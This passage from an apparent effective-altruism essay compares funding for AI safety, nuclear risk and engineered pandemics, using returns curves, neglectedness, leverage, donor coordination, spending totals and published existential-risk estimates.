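A larger grant strengthens the small field's case if its returns are increasing but weakens it if they are logarithmic. If each doubling of the small field's budget removed 10% of its risk, the next dollar would break even at a risk of 0.1%, but a $90 million block would break even only at 0.37%, because returns would diminish a lot as the budget grew tenfold. At a risk of 0.1%, the block does more good in AI safety on either curve.

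The funder could be wrong about the curve. Suppose either returns rise as described or the whole $90 million achieves nothing. At a risk of 2%, the block is still the better choice if the funder thinks the rising curve is at least 31% likely.

The funder can also stop early. After $8 million, the next dollar does as much good in the other field as in AI safety, and after about $16 million the total good done is also equal. If the first $8 million achieved nothing, the funder would have given up a reduction of about 0.012 percentage points in AI risk, compared with a net gain of 0.27 points from the full block if the curve is right. The potential loss from a trial therefore seems small, but a trial only helps if $8 million of work can show which curve the field is on. Nobody can observe the risk falling, so the funder would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether trained staff and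 working equipment are making the next project easier.

Returns also depend on how quickly the money is spent. A field that suddenly gets ten times its usual budget may not find enough competent people within a year, and its returns would then diminish. Spreading the same $90 million over several years could leave time to train them.

### Why the best marginal option can be the wrong choice

When returns diminish in every field, a funder can give each dollar to whichever field currently has the highest marginal return. This works because the first dollars in each field are the most productive, so a funder never has to fund less productive work in a field to reach more productive work.

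The rule can fail badly under increasing returns. A funder with $90 million who followed it in the 2% example would give everything to AI safety, where the return on the next million would fall only from 0.00144 to 0.00132 percentage points. They would achieve less than a third of what the same money could do in the other field. Under the rule, they would put about $800 million into AI safety before giving the other field anything.

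Spreading money across fields can also be a mistake. If two small fields were on the rising curve, each addressing a 2% risk with a $10 million budget, splitting $90 million equally between them would lower the total risk by 0.234 percentage points, while giving it all to one would lower it by 0.396 points.

Small changes in an estimate can then completely change the decision. In this example, a funder choosing between AI safety and one small field should give the small field nothing if its risk is 0.62% and the full $90 million if it is 0.64%. With diminishing returns, a slightly higher risk estimate usually justifies only slightly more money.

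A more suitable method is for the funder to estimate what share of a problem each project could solve if it went well, how much money it would need for a good chance of that, and how likely it would be to succeed with that money. The funder multiplies the size of the problem by the share and the probability, divides by the cost, and funds the project with the highest result that fits the budget, then repeats the process with the remaining money. The method works best when the budget is much larger than the cost of a typical project. It can still miss the best combination of projects, but when there are only a few fields, a funder can compare all the reasonable ways to divide the money.

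A commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* suggests adapting the three factors instead, by measuring neglectedness for an investment of a stated size. A $90 million investment is a 9% increase for AI safety and a 900% increase for the other field. Tractability must then be the share of the risk that this increase removes, divided by the percentage increase. This method correctly gives the block's average return, but the funder needs a new tractability estimate for each grant size.

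### Donors who can't fund a whole block

Someone with $90,000 can't take a field from $10 million to $100 million, so the value of their gift depends on how much other donors give. If nobody else gives more, the gift has only the marginal return of 0.0008 percentage points per million, and AI safety is the better choice.

If enough donors agree to fund the block together, each can reasonably value their contribution at the block's average return of 0.0044 percentage points per million dollars, about three times the return from AI safety. They shouldn't each count the whole benefit, even if the block would fail if any one of them withdrew, because a thousand donors giving $90,000 each would then together claim a thousand times the reduction in risk they had achieved.

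Alternatively, larger funders might complete the block anyway and give $90,000 less. The small donor's gift then frees up $90,000 of their money and does as much good as whatever they do with that money.

Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* shows how two donors with the same goal can miss the better option. Each chooses between an ordinary intervention with diminishing returns and a campaign for institutional change that works only if both fund it. The result is worth 2 if both choose the campaign, 1 if both choose the ordinary intervention, and 0.6 if they choose differently. A donor who expects the other to fund the ordinary intervention should do the same, so they can end up with half of what was possible. With these values, a donor should choose the campaign if there is at least a 22% chance that the other will too.

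Broi concludes that donors may need to talk to each other, and that it may be better to save money until there is enough for the larger project. Conditional pledges also help, because a platform can return everyone's money if the total falls short. In a donor lottery, people pool their money and a random draw, weighted by contribution, picks one of them to decide where all of it goes. A $90,000 ticket in a $90 million lottery gives the donor a one-in-a-thousand chance to fund the whole block. The ticket's expected effect per dollar equals the block's average, which is 5.5 times what the donor would achieve by giving to the small field directly.

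Broi also warns that taking the easy opportunities first can make a larger change harder. For example, if a charity provides a service the state should provide, the people most likely to lobby the government may start using the charity instead of campaigning. Two separate returns curves can't show this, because money spent on one option changes the returns to the other.

*Against neglectedness* argues instead that every resource contributed to an all-or-nothing problem has equal value, because nobody benefits until all the work is done. This is a fair way to share the credit afterwards, but a funder making a decision should look at the remaining cost. If a project needs $100 million in total, a funder must add $90 million to get the whole benefit when others have spent $10 million, but only $10 million when others have spent $90 million. So a funder who can finish either of two equally valuable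 projects should prefer the less neglected one.

### Leverage

A small budget is a point in a field's favour only when returns diminish, so MacAskill and colleagues propose replacing neglectedness with leverage, the ratio of what the next unit of work achieves to the average over the whole course. If X is progress, W is the work done so far, and a full solution requires total work W₀ and brings total progress X₀, then:

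leverage = (dX/dW) ÷ (X₀ ÷ W₀)

MacAskill and colleagues also allow the benchmark to be a partial solution. For the small field in the example, it can be the point where $100 million has removed 20% of the risk, an average of 0.2% per million. At $10 million, the next million removes about 0.04%, a fifth of that average, so leverage is 0.2. At $100 million, leverage is 2, but the field is only a tenth as neglected as it was at $10 million.

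For a block, it makes more sense to take the average return from today's budget onwards. With the $90 million block, AI safety's leverage is 1.04 and the small field's is 0.18. Dividing each field's marginal return by its leverage gives its average return on the block. AI safety's marginal return is 1.8 times the small field's, but the small field's average return on the block is 3.2 times AI safety's.

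MacAskill and colleagues point out that leverage can be high in a well-funded field. But calculating leverage requires both the slope of the curve and the work needed to reach the benchmark, and a funder who knows both has little need for leverage as a separate factor.

### Do charitable fields reach diminishing returns by themselves?

Economists have reason to expect diminishing or constant returns among competing firms. A firm with increasing returns can lower its costs by expanding and then undercut its rivals, so it keeps growing until its returns stop increasing. If several firms still compete, they have probably all reached that point.

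Charities face weaker pressure of this kind. A charity that distributes malaria nets could perhaps borrow money to expand, show donors that its costs had fallen, and repay the loan from the extra donations. Researchers working on a rare catastrophe would find this much harder because they would struggle to show that their returns were increasing. Many donors also don't choose by cost-effectiveness. A field could therefore stay small for decades even though a larger budget would make each dollar more productive.

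On the other side, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) distinguishes an organisation's true returns from the returns a donor should expect. It accepts that true returns often rise over some intervals, but argues that expected returns generally fall. This is partly because donors are uncertain where the productive range begins, as they are with thresholds of unknown size. Broi concedes that the same may be true of campaigns to change a law.

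The centre's companion piece makes the usual point that organisations take their best opportunities first, so if the quality of those opportunities declines smoothly, returns should too. It also argues that money an organisation can't yet spend on its main programmes isn't wasted, because the organisation can use it to build capacity or hold it in reserve. A small field can use reserves to combine many modest gifts into a large block, if its organisations are willing to wait.

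The argument about best opportunities works well when projects are small compared with the budget. Suppose a field has three projects that cost $5 million each and remove 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1% of a risk. Each may achieve nothing until it is nearly complete, but returns still diminish over the full $15 million. Increasing returns are much more plausible if the budget is $10 million, the best project costs $90 million, and nobody can usefully do a tenth of it. This is probably why 80,000 Hours expects increasing returns to be more common within organisations than across whole problem areas, which usually contain many separate projects.

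The square curve in the example is therefore a strong assumption, because it implies that ten times the money achieves 100 times as much. The Centre for Effective Altruism quotes the rough intuition of Holden Karnofsky, an experienced grantmaker, that giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. He meant this for the range of funding he was considering, not for a field's first few million dollars, but it is still far below what the square curve implies.

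Large funders can also do some of what expanding firms do in a market. Coefficient Giving's lead fund put several times the field's previous annual budget into lead poisoning in a single year, so foundations don't always wait for a small field to grow. If a foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars has looked closely at a $10 million field and decided against giving it a large block of funding, that is some evidence that returns there aren't increasing. The decision is much weaker evidence if the foundation only considered what the next $1 million would do, because in the 2% example it would then have chosen AI safety.

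## How much is spent now and what counts

The comparisons so far have mostly used invented budgets. The size of the real ones depends on what counts as spending. A *narrow count* includes only philanthropy aimed at a risk, and a *broad count* adds government and company work. On the narrow count, AI safety has roughly 40 to 60 times as much money as nuclear risk reduction, but nuclear risk reduction may have more if government work is included.

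### AI safety

The newest overall estimate comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists 13 funders and tries to count only the AI safety part of each one's giving, often by best guess. Its rows add up as follows:

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
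| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | New commitments, some lasting several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target from a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | Money it plans to mobilise |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Its main grant round |
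| Seven others | 32 | 138 | Mostly estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving's $409 million for 2025 combines $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, so some of it may have gone to risks other than AI. Its September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, gives a 2025 figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (which includes training people and supporting new organisations), up from $168 million in 2024. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund points out that its public list of grants omits its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

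SFF also supports other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the websites of 89 recommended organisations to assign each to one or two causes, and found that 86% of about $34 million went to AI. Counting only that share of SFF's funding and using Coefficient Giving's own figure lowers the 2025 total from $566 million to about $500 million. The true total is higher if Coefficient Giving's $351 million leaves out its AI policy grants.

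The 2026 total is less certain. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but it hadn't published a list by November. Astralis had mobilised more than $60 million by August, and its goal of $100 million in grants is for 2027. If the OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million, Longview repeats its $60 million from 2025 and Astralis stops at $60 million, the total is $1.55 billion. I'd round this to $1.6 billion, though it includes Macroscopic's upper limit, which covers animal welfare as well as AI.

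Some money appears in two rows. Coefficient Giving made a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund, and the former Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, which has its own row. Even if all of BlueDot's expected grants in 2026 used Coefficient Giving's money, these overlaps would come to about $16 million, or 1% of the total.

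Donors who give through advisers could cause a larger overlap. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation directed over $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures, its main funder. Longview also advises wealthy donors, and both organisations could count a gift they both helped to arrange. Published figures don't show how often this happens.

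Grant commitments also differ from annual spending because a grant can cover several years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If grantees spent every grant evenly over two years, they would spend about $675 million of Coefficient Giving's money in 2026, a third less than it committed that year. Annual commitment totals for a fast-growing field therefore overstate how much work is happening now.

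Government spending adds relatively little. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, puts the current budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main US government body for testing advanced AI, at about $15 million. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027. The institute estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, and describes that amount as comparable to the budgets of similar organisations elsewhere. If Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about $84 million, the two governments together spend roughly $100 million a year.

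Adding smaller public programmes risks more double counting. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian projects within the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British institute. The fund's other backers include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, both of which are already listed in Manifund's table.

The largest unknown is how much AI companies spend on internal safety research. There doesn't seem to be a reliable published total, and any estimate would depend on what counts as safety. Work that stops a chatbot from insulting customers improves the product but may do little to reduce existential risk. However, some methods developed for products also help control more capable systems.

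### Nuclear risk

Philanthropy for nuclear risk is much smaller, and the available totals are older. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports, using data from a network of foundations called the Peace and Security Funders Group, that private funders gave about $47 million a year to work on nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020. About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, which then decided to leave the field. Toma expected the total to fall only to $42 million a year after MacArthur left, because Longview was starting to make grants.

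Annual totals vary a lot. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, lists totals of $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021, taken from a related database. A few large multi-year grants can make one year's total high and the next year's low. GiveWell's older *Nuclear security* estimated that major US foundations gave about $30 million a year.

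Recent announcements suggest that philanthropic funding for reducing nuclear risk is still low. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025), the foundation is the field's largest remaining philanthropic funder. It also leads a consortium that *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) puts at $10.2 million over two years. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports $5.4 million of grants in its first round. Together these come to less than $14 million a year, and some of that may be counted twice because Longview also contributes to the consortium. Other funders exist, so a range of $27–42 million seems reasonable for the whole field.

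Even that narrow count is generous, because the totals cover nuclear policy in general, including work to keep bomb material away from terrorists. A terrorist bomb could kill a great many people but is much less likely than a large nuclear war to threaten humanity's survival.

Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts US government spending on civilian nuclear risk reduction, which it describes as arms control, safeguards and threat reduction, at about $2.3 billion a year. That is more than 50 times the philanthropic total, and including other governments' work would make the broad count higher.

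Spending on nuclear weapons themselves shouldn't count. ICAN's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion* adds up the nuclear budgets of nine countries. ICAN campaigns to abolish these weapons and regards that money as a source of danger. Someone who thinks deterrence prevents war might include it, but more weapons could also make a war worse. Parts of the budget, such as spending on safer launch procedures, probably reduce the risk. If those parts made up 1% of the total, they would add $1.2 billion to the broad count.

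### Catastrophic biological risk

Coefficient Giving also reports biosecurity grants of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 up to September. If that pace continued, the 2026 total would be at least $200 million. SFF's 2025 round adds about $2.4 million, based on the 7% share in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. These figures leave out other foundations, so they are a minimum.

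The inclusion rule is fairly strict. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, a 2026 call for applications, covers work that prevents engineered biological threats or improves the response if prevention fails. This excludes most ordinary public health work, such as routine vaccination.

But it doesn't keep the field separate from AI safety. The same call warns that AI could help people develop new biological weapons, so a project to stop AI systems from giving that help could count in either field. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme also includes biological defence. If half of its $130 million went there, the 2026 funding gap between AI safety and biosecurity would fall from about 8 to about 6.

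A broad count is much harder. Governments pay for vaccines, disease surveillance and defence against biological attacks, but these budgets cover natural outbreaks and small incidents as well as pandemics that could end civilisation. There is no agreed total for the part that addresses such pandemics. Counting it as zero would be badly wrong, so the next table gives the amount of government spending that would close the gap.

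### The funding gap under each count

In the table, a funding gap below 1 means the other field has more money than AI safety. The broad count of AI safety funding includes $1.6 billion from philanthropy and $100 million from government. The last column adds an invented $1 billion for research inside AI companies.

| Other field | Narrow count, 2025 | Narrow count, 2026 | Broad count, 2026, without company research | Broad count, 2026, with $1 billion of company research |
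|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | 12–18 | 38–59 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Catastrophic biological risk | 7 | 8 | 1 if relevant government work is $1.5 billion | 1 if relevant government work is $2.5 billion |

The gap between AI safety and nuclear spending depends mostly on whether government work counts. For the broad gap to match even the lower end of the narrow one, AI safety spending would have to be about $89 billion a year. Mixing the two counts can also mislead. AI safety's broad total, which includes company research, is 64 times the $42 million of nuclear philanthropy, but this compares all work on AI safety with a small part of the work on nuclear risk.

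The biological gap hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, although philanthropy for AI safety roughly tripled, because biosecurity grew almost as fast. The nuclear gap rose because its philanthropic total probably didn't grow much. (The 2026 column uses the same nuclear range as the 2025 one, since there is no newer total.)

The right count depends on the purpose. The narrow one is useful if government programmes do little to reduce existential risk or don't fund the best opportunities open to philanthropists. Toma argues that private money pays for independent research and public pressure, which can check governments. Longview says philanthropy moves faster and reaches work that official channels don't support. Both depend on or promote this kind of giving, so they have an interest in the argument. It is still plausible, because a government is unlikely to fund campaigns against its own weapons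 policy.

Which spending is counted also changes how much MacArthur's exit should matter to a funder. Toma expected the exit to reduce funding by a net $5 million a year. If returns are logarithmic in annual spending, a fall from $47 million to $42 million makes the next dollar 12% more valuable. If the $2.3 billion of government work counts in full, the same loss makes the next dollar only 0.2% more valuable.

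A long list of unfunded proposals is more direct evidence of how much use an extra dollar would be than either total. Longview received nearly 500 applications in its first nuclear round, considered over $68 million in proposals promising, and paid out $5.4 million. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint in AI safety is staff time and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. An extra dollar may therefore be easier to use in the nuclear field now. But funders can call a proposal promising without knowing how much it would reduce the risk, and applicants have little reason to ask for less than they could use.

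The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that MacArthur left the nuclear field because it no longer saw a way to reach its main goal, despite good evidence of its grantees' impact. That goal was to end production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. An experienced funder's departure is some evidence of low tractability, but missing such an ambitious goal is weak evidence about whether more modest ones are achievable.

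### Discounting partly relevant work

Most government work falls between fully relevant and irrelevant. An analyst can give each dollar a weight equal to the good it does about the existential risk, relative to a dollar spent directly on that risk. The relevant total is then:

relevant spending = direct spending + (weight × partly relevant spending)

If an average dollar of the $2.3 billion for civilian nuclear risk reduction does a tenth as much to prevent an existential catastrophe as a dollar of nuclear philanthropy, the $2.3 billion counts as $230 million. Adding the $42 million of philanthropy brings the nuclear total to $272 million, and AI safety's $1.7 billion is about six times that. AI safety spending is 26 times the nuclear total if the average civilian dollar does a hundredth as much as a philanthropic one, and 0.7 times if it does just as much.

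A 10% weight is a guess, but a more useful one than 0% or 100%. An analyst with a breakdown of the budget could improve on it by weighting arms control more heavily than programmes that mainly guard against terrorism.

AI safety's broad total should be weighted for relevance too, because it includes work that isn't mainly meant to prevent an existential catastrophe. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, for example, covers AI's effects on young people, and Macroscopic's AI work covers the welfare of AI systems. If only half of the total were relevant, the gap with a 10% nuclear weight would fall from sixfold to threefold.

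Whenever the spending total changes, the tractability estimate has to change too. An analyst who adds $230 million of government work to the nuclear field's $42 million, but keeps a tractability estimate based on doubling the $42 million, will understate the next dollar's value more than sixfold.

### Annual spending, past work and future work

These totals are all *annual flow*, which is what a field spends in a year. *Accumulated stock* is everything it has spent so far, and *expected future spending* is what it will probably spend before its work has to succeed. The input to a returns curve should be whichever of these determines how many good opportunities are left.

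Annual flow is the best measure for work that people have to repeat, such as disease monitoring, which needs staff every year. Stock matters more for research, because a theorem only has to be proved once. If the problem has a deadline, future work matters too, because other people may take the same opportunities before then. For this case, Cotton-Barratt counts all the relevant work, past and future, that a field will receive before the deadline.

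The gap between AI safety and nuclear funding is much smaller when measured by cumulative rather than annual funding. A database that Manifund launched in 2026 tracks $3.5 billion in AI safety grants going back to 2007. Nuclear philanthropy is much older. Carnegie alone has given more than $160 million over four decades, and Persbo and Seyle cite a count of 75 foundations that funded international security in 1984, compared with 25 ten years later. If nuclear philanthropy averaged $47 million a year for 40 years, its total is about $1.9 billion. The AI safety total is less than twice that, although AI safety will receive about 40 times as much as nuclear work in 2026.

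Counting every past dollar equally probably exaggerates the value of old nuclear work, because experts retire and treaties end. Toma warned in 2022 that New START, which limited US and Russian arsenals, would expire in February 2026. If past work loses 10% of its relevance each year, 40 years of spending at $47 million a year leaves a stock of only about $460 million, and the gap rises to nearly 8. Applying the same discount to AI safety would lower the gap only slightly, because most of that field's money is recent.

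Biosecurity shows a smaller version of the same effect. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity page gives a total of more than $260 million, according to a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki. For AI safety, Longterm Wiki repeats a figure of about $336 million for 2017–2024, though an automated check on the site could not verify it. Adding the $351 million from 2025 gives about $687 million, or about 2.6 times the biosecurity total. In 2025 alone, Coefficient Giving spent 5.4 times as much on AI safety as on biosecurity.

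### What a threefold rise does

Under logarithmic returns, the marginal return is inversely proportional to relevant spending, so if that spending triples and nothing else changes, the next dollar does a third as much good.

Philanthropy for AI safety rose from about $500 million in 2025 to $1.6 billion in 2026. If annual spending is the right measure, the next dollar in 2026 is worth about 31% as much as it was in 2025. If cumulative spending is the right measure, and the total was, say, $1.9 billion at the end of 2025 and $3.5 billion a year later, the next dollar is worth 54% as much.

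The fall would be smaller still in an older field. If a field has spent the same amount each year for 40 years and then triples its budget for one year, its stock grows from 40 years' worth of normal spending to 43, and the value of the next dollar falls by only 7%. If the budget stayed tripled, the stock would slowly approach three times what it would otherwise have been, and the marginal return would approach a third of what it would have been.

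One year's growth can therefore be a poor reason to abandon AI safety, or to assume that a long-established field has become crowded. It matters more whether the growth will last. Coefficient Giving expects more philanthropic money to enter the fields where it works, though it doesn't know how much or when. A funder who expects AI safety to grow quickly for many years should use a larger total than today's stock, and so value the next dollar less.

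### Earlier deadlines

How much future spending counts depends on when the field needs a solution. Cotton-Barratt argues that an earlier deadline makes a dollar today more valuable, because fewer other people will have time to work on the problem. If x is the total relevant work done before the deadline, the chance that an extra unit of work makes the difference between solving the problem in time and not is proportional to 1/x.

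Suppose AI safety has a stock of $3.5 billion and continues to receive $1.6 billion a year. If it needs solutions in three years, total spending by then will be $8.3 billion. If it has 20 years, the total will be $35.5 billion. An extra dollar now is about 4.3 times as likely to make the difference in the first case as in the second. If the annual budget kept growing, this ratio would be larger.

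The effect is multiplied by the chance of facing each deadline. If the early case were a tenth as likely as the later one, work aimed at the later case would be worth more, despite the extra competition. Cotton-Barratt also adjusts for how relevant today's work will be, because researchers know better what to do about systems that arrive soon than about systems that may look quite different decades from now.

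In 2015 he asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare two cases: human-level AI arriving within 20 years, and arriving 20–70 years from now. Their median estimate was that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one. They also thought that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant in the early case, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra dollar aimed at early AI would be about three times as valuable as one aimed at later AI.

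Only a handful of people gave each estimate, and their answers varied widely. For the ratio of total work, the five answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, the early case would be worth between about half and ten times as much as the later one. The estimates are also more than ten years old, so the method is now more useful than the result.

That calculation assumes today's work doesn't affect how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that if someone increases the work done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher as the field grows. An extra dollar then attracts more work for as long as the field has time to grow, which cancels the advantage of an early deadline. The comparison now depends on how much past work each problem has received. The researchers' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much,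 so the value of work on the earlier problem relative to the later one is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on the later problem is therefore about 1.5 times as valuable.

He expects the truth to lie between the two models. Where it lies depends on what the money buys. A grant to train new researchers can increase the amount of work for decades, but it does little good if the deadline is in two years. A grant for experiments on current AI systems can help much sooner. Coefficient Giving thinks money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan.

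When the deadline is uncertain, averaging the possible totals understates the value of an extra dollar. Suppose the $8.3 billion and $35.5 billion cases are equally likely, and an extra dollar is equally relevant in both. The average total is $21.9 billion, but the dollar's expected value depends on the average of 1/x, where x is the total. That average is the same as for a certain total of about $13.5 billion, so using $21.9 billion would understate the dollar's value by almost 40%.

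An early deadline can also narrow the funding gap between AI safety and nuclear risk. Nuclear war could happen in any year, so nuclear work has no single deadline, but we can compare the total funding each field will have received by the same date. If nuclear philanthropy stays at $42 million a year and starts from an undiscounted stock of $1.9 billion, it reaches $2 billion in three years and $2.7 billion in 20. AI safety's total is about 4 times as large at the earlier date and 13 times as large at the later one. Someone who expects dangerous AI very soon should therefore use a much smaller gap than the one between this year's budgets, at least for research that keeps its value.

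## The comparison for nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Published estimates put the existential risk from AI at about 5 to 170 times the risk from nuclear war, and 3 to 50 times the risk from an engineered pandemic. Philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026 is 38–59 times the funding for nuclear risk and about 8 times the funding for catastrophic biological risk. Each funding ratio falls within the corresponding range of risk ratios, so under logarithmic returns the choice of risk estimate can decide which field should get the next dollar.

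### The estimates

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by about 2120 at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. These are personal judgements, and he asked readers not to treat them as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat that they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, AI risk could be 11 to 900 times nuclear risk and one-third to 27 times pandemic risk.

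The other main source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and competed for prizes for the best explanations. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither group's views changed much over four months of discussion.

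The institute asked about engineered pandemics only in surveys before and after the tournament, because it worried that a long discussion of how to kill everyone with a pathogen could be dangerous. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only seven biorisk experts completed the second survey.

The next table gives the tournament's median forecasts. The AI figures come from Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the nuclear ones from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. The last row instead gives one person's estimates, from *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*. Their author calls them poorly thought out, but they usefully illustrate the view that AI risk is very high.

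| Estimate | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | AI ÷ pandemic | AI ÷ nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 3 | 100 |
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 3 | 5.5 |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 38 | 5.1 |
| *Is it so much to ask*, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 50% | 1% | 0.3% | 50 | 167 |

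Experts gave extinction from AI about eight times the probability that superforecasters did, and extinction from nuclear war about seven times, so the two groups' AI–nuclear ratios are almost the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports that individuals who gave higher estimates for AI usually gave higher ones for nuclear and biological risk. For engineered pandemics, however, the experts' figure is 100 times the superforecasters', so the two groups' AI–pandemic ratios are very different.

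Another weakness of the expert ratios is that they compare answers from different groups of people. The 3% came from AI specialists and the 0.55% from 13 nuclear specialists. Experts from outside the nuclear field put the probability of nuclear extinction at 0.19%, which would raise the ratio to 16. Specialists in existential risk as a whole put it at 0.7%, which would lower the ratio to 4.3.

### Extinction and other catastrophes

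Ord's figures cover any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whereas the tournament's extinction figures cover only outcomes that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. If AI systems took permanent control and left most people alive, Ord's definition would probably include it, but the tournament's wouldn't. The same applies to a nuclear war whose survivors could never rebuild.

Nobody in the tournament estimated the risk of existential catastrophes that leave survivors, and including them could change the ratio a lot. If AI is as likely to cause such a catastrophe as to cause extinction, the experts' 3% becomes 6%, and AI risk is 11 times nuclear risk. But if nuclear war is also four times as likely to cause such a catastrophe as to cause extinction, the nuclear figure becomes 2.75% and the ratio drops to 2.2.

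The tournament also asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of how often people expected a catastrophe to end in extinction:

| Risk and group | More than 10% die by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
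| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war, experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pandemic, experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Engineered pandemic, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups' estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill a tenth of humanity differ less than fourfold. Most of their hundredfold disagreement about extinction is about what would happen after such a pandemic. Seven people's survey answers are weak evidence on that question, so the AI–pandemic ratio is probably the least reliable number in this comparison.

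Much of the disagreement about nuclear war was over *nuclear winter*, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would cause one. Those who thought extinction very unlikely pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic.

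Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. For a funder who cared about such a catastrophe as much as about extinction, the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk would be about 0.5. With logarithmic returns, that funder would give the next dollar to nuclear work, even if all $2.3 billion spent on US civilian nuclear work counted as spending to reduce the risk.

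### Evidence since 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

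Across all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. Accuracy on these questions is therefore not a reason to prefer either the experts' extinction estimates or the superforecasters' lower ones.

Faster AI progress is a reason to update both groups' figures. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or change the economy as much. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Someone confident of AGI by 2070 should use the higher numbers. If nuclear risk stays the same, the AI–nuclear ratio becomes 14 for superforecasters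 and 11 for experts. These ratios don't account for the possibility that AGI makes nuclear war more or less likely.

The newest survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), conducted in May and June. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The institute also calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk for each respondent. The median share among experts was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress. If AI accounts for two-thirds of the total and the causes don't overlap, AI is at least twice as likely as either nuclear war or a pandemic to cause a catastrophe on this scale. The survey didn't separate the other causes and included no question about extinction.

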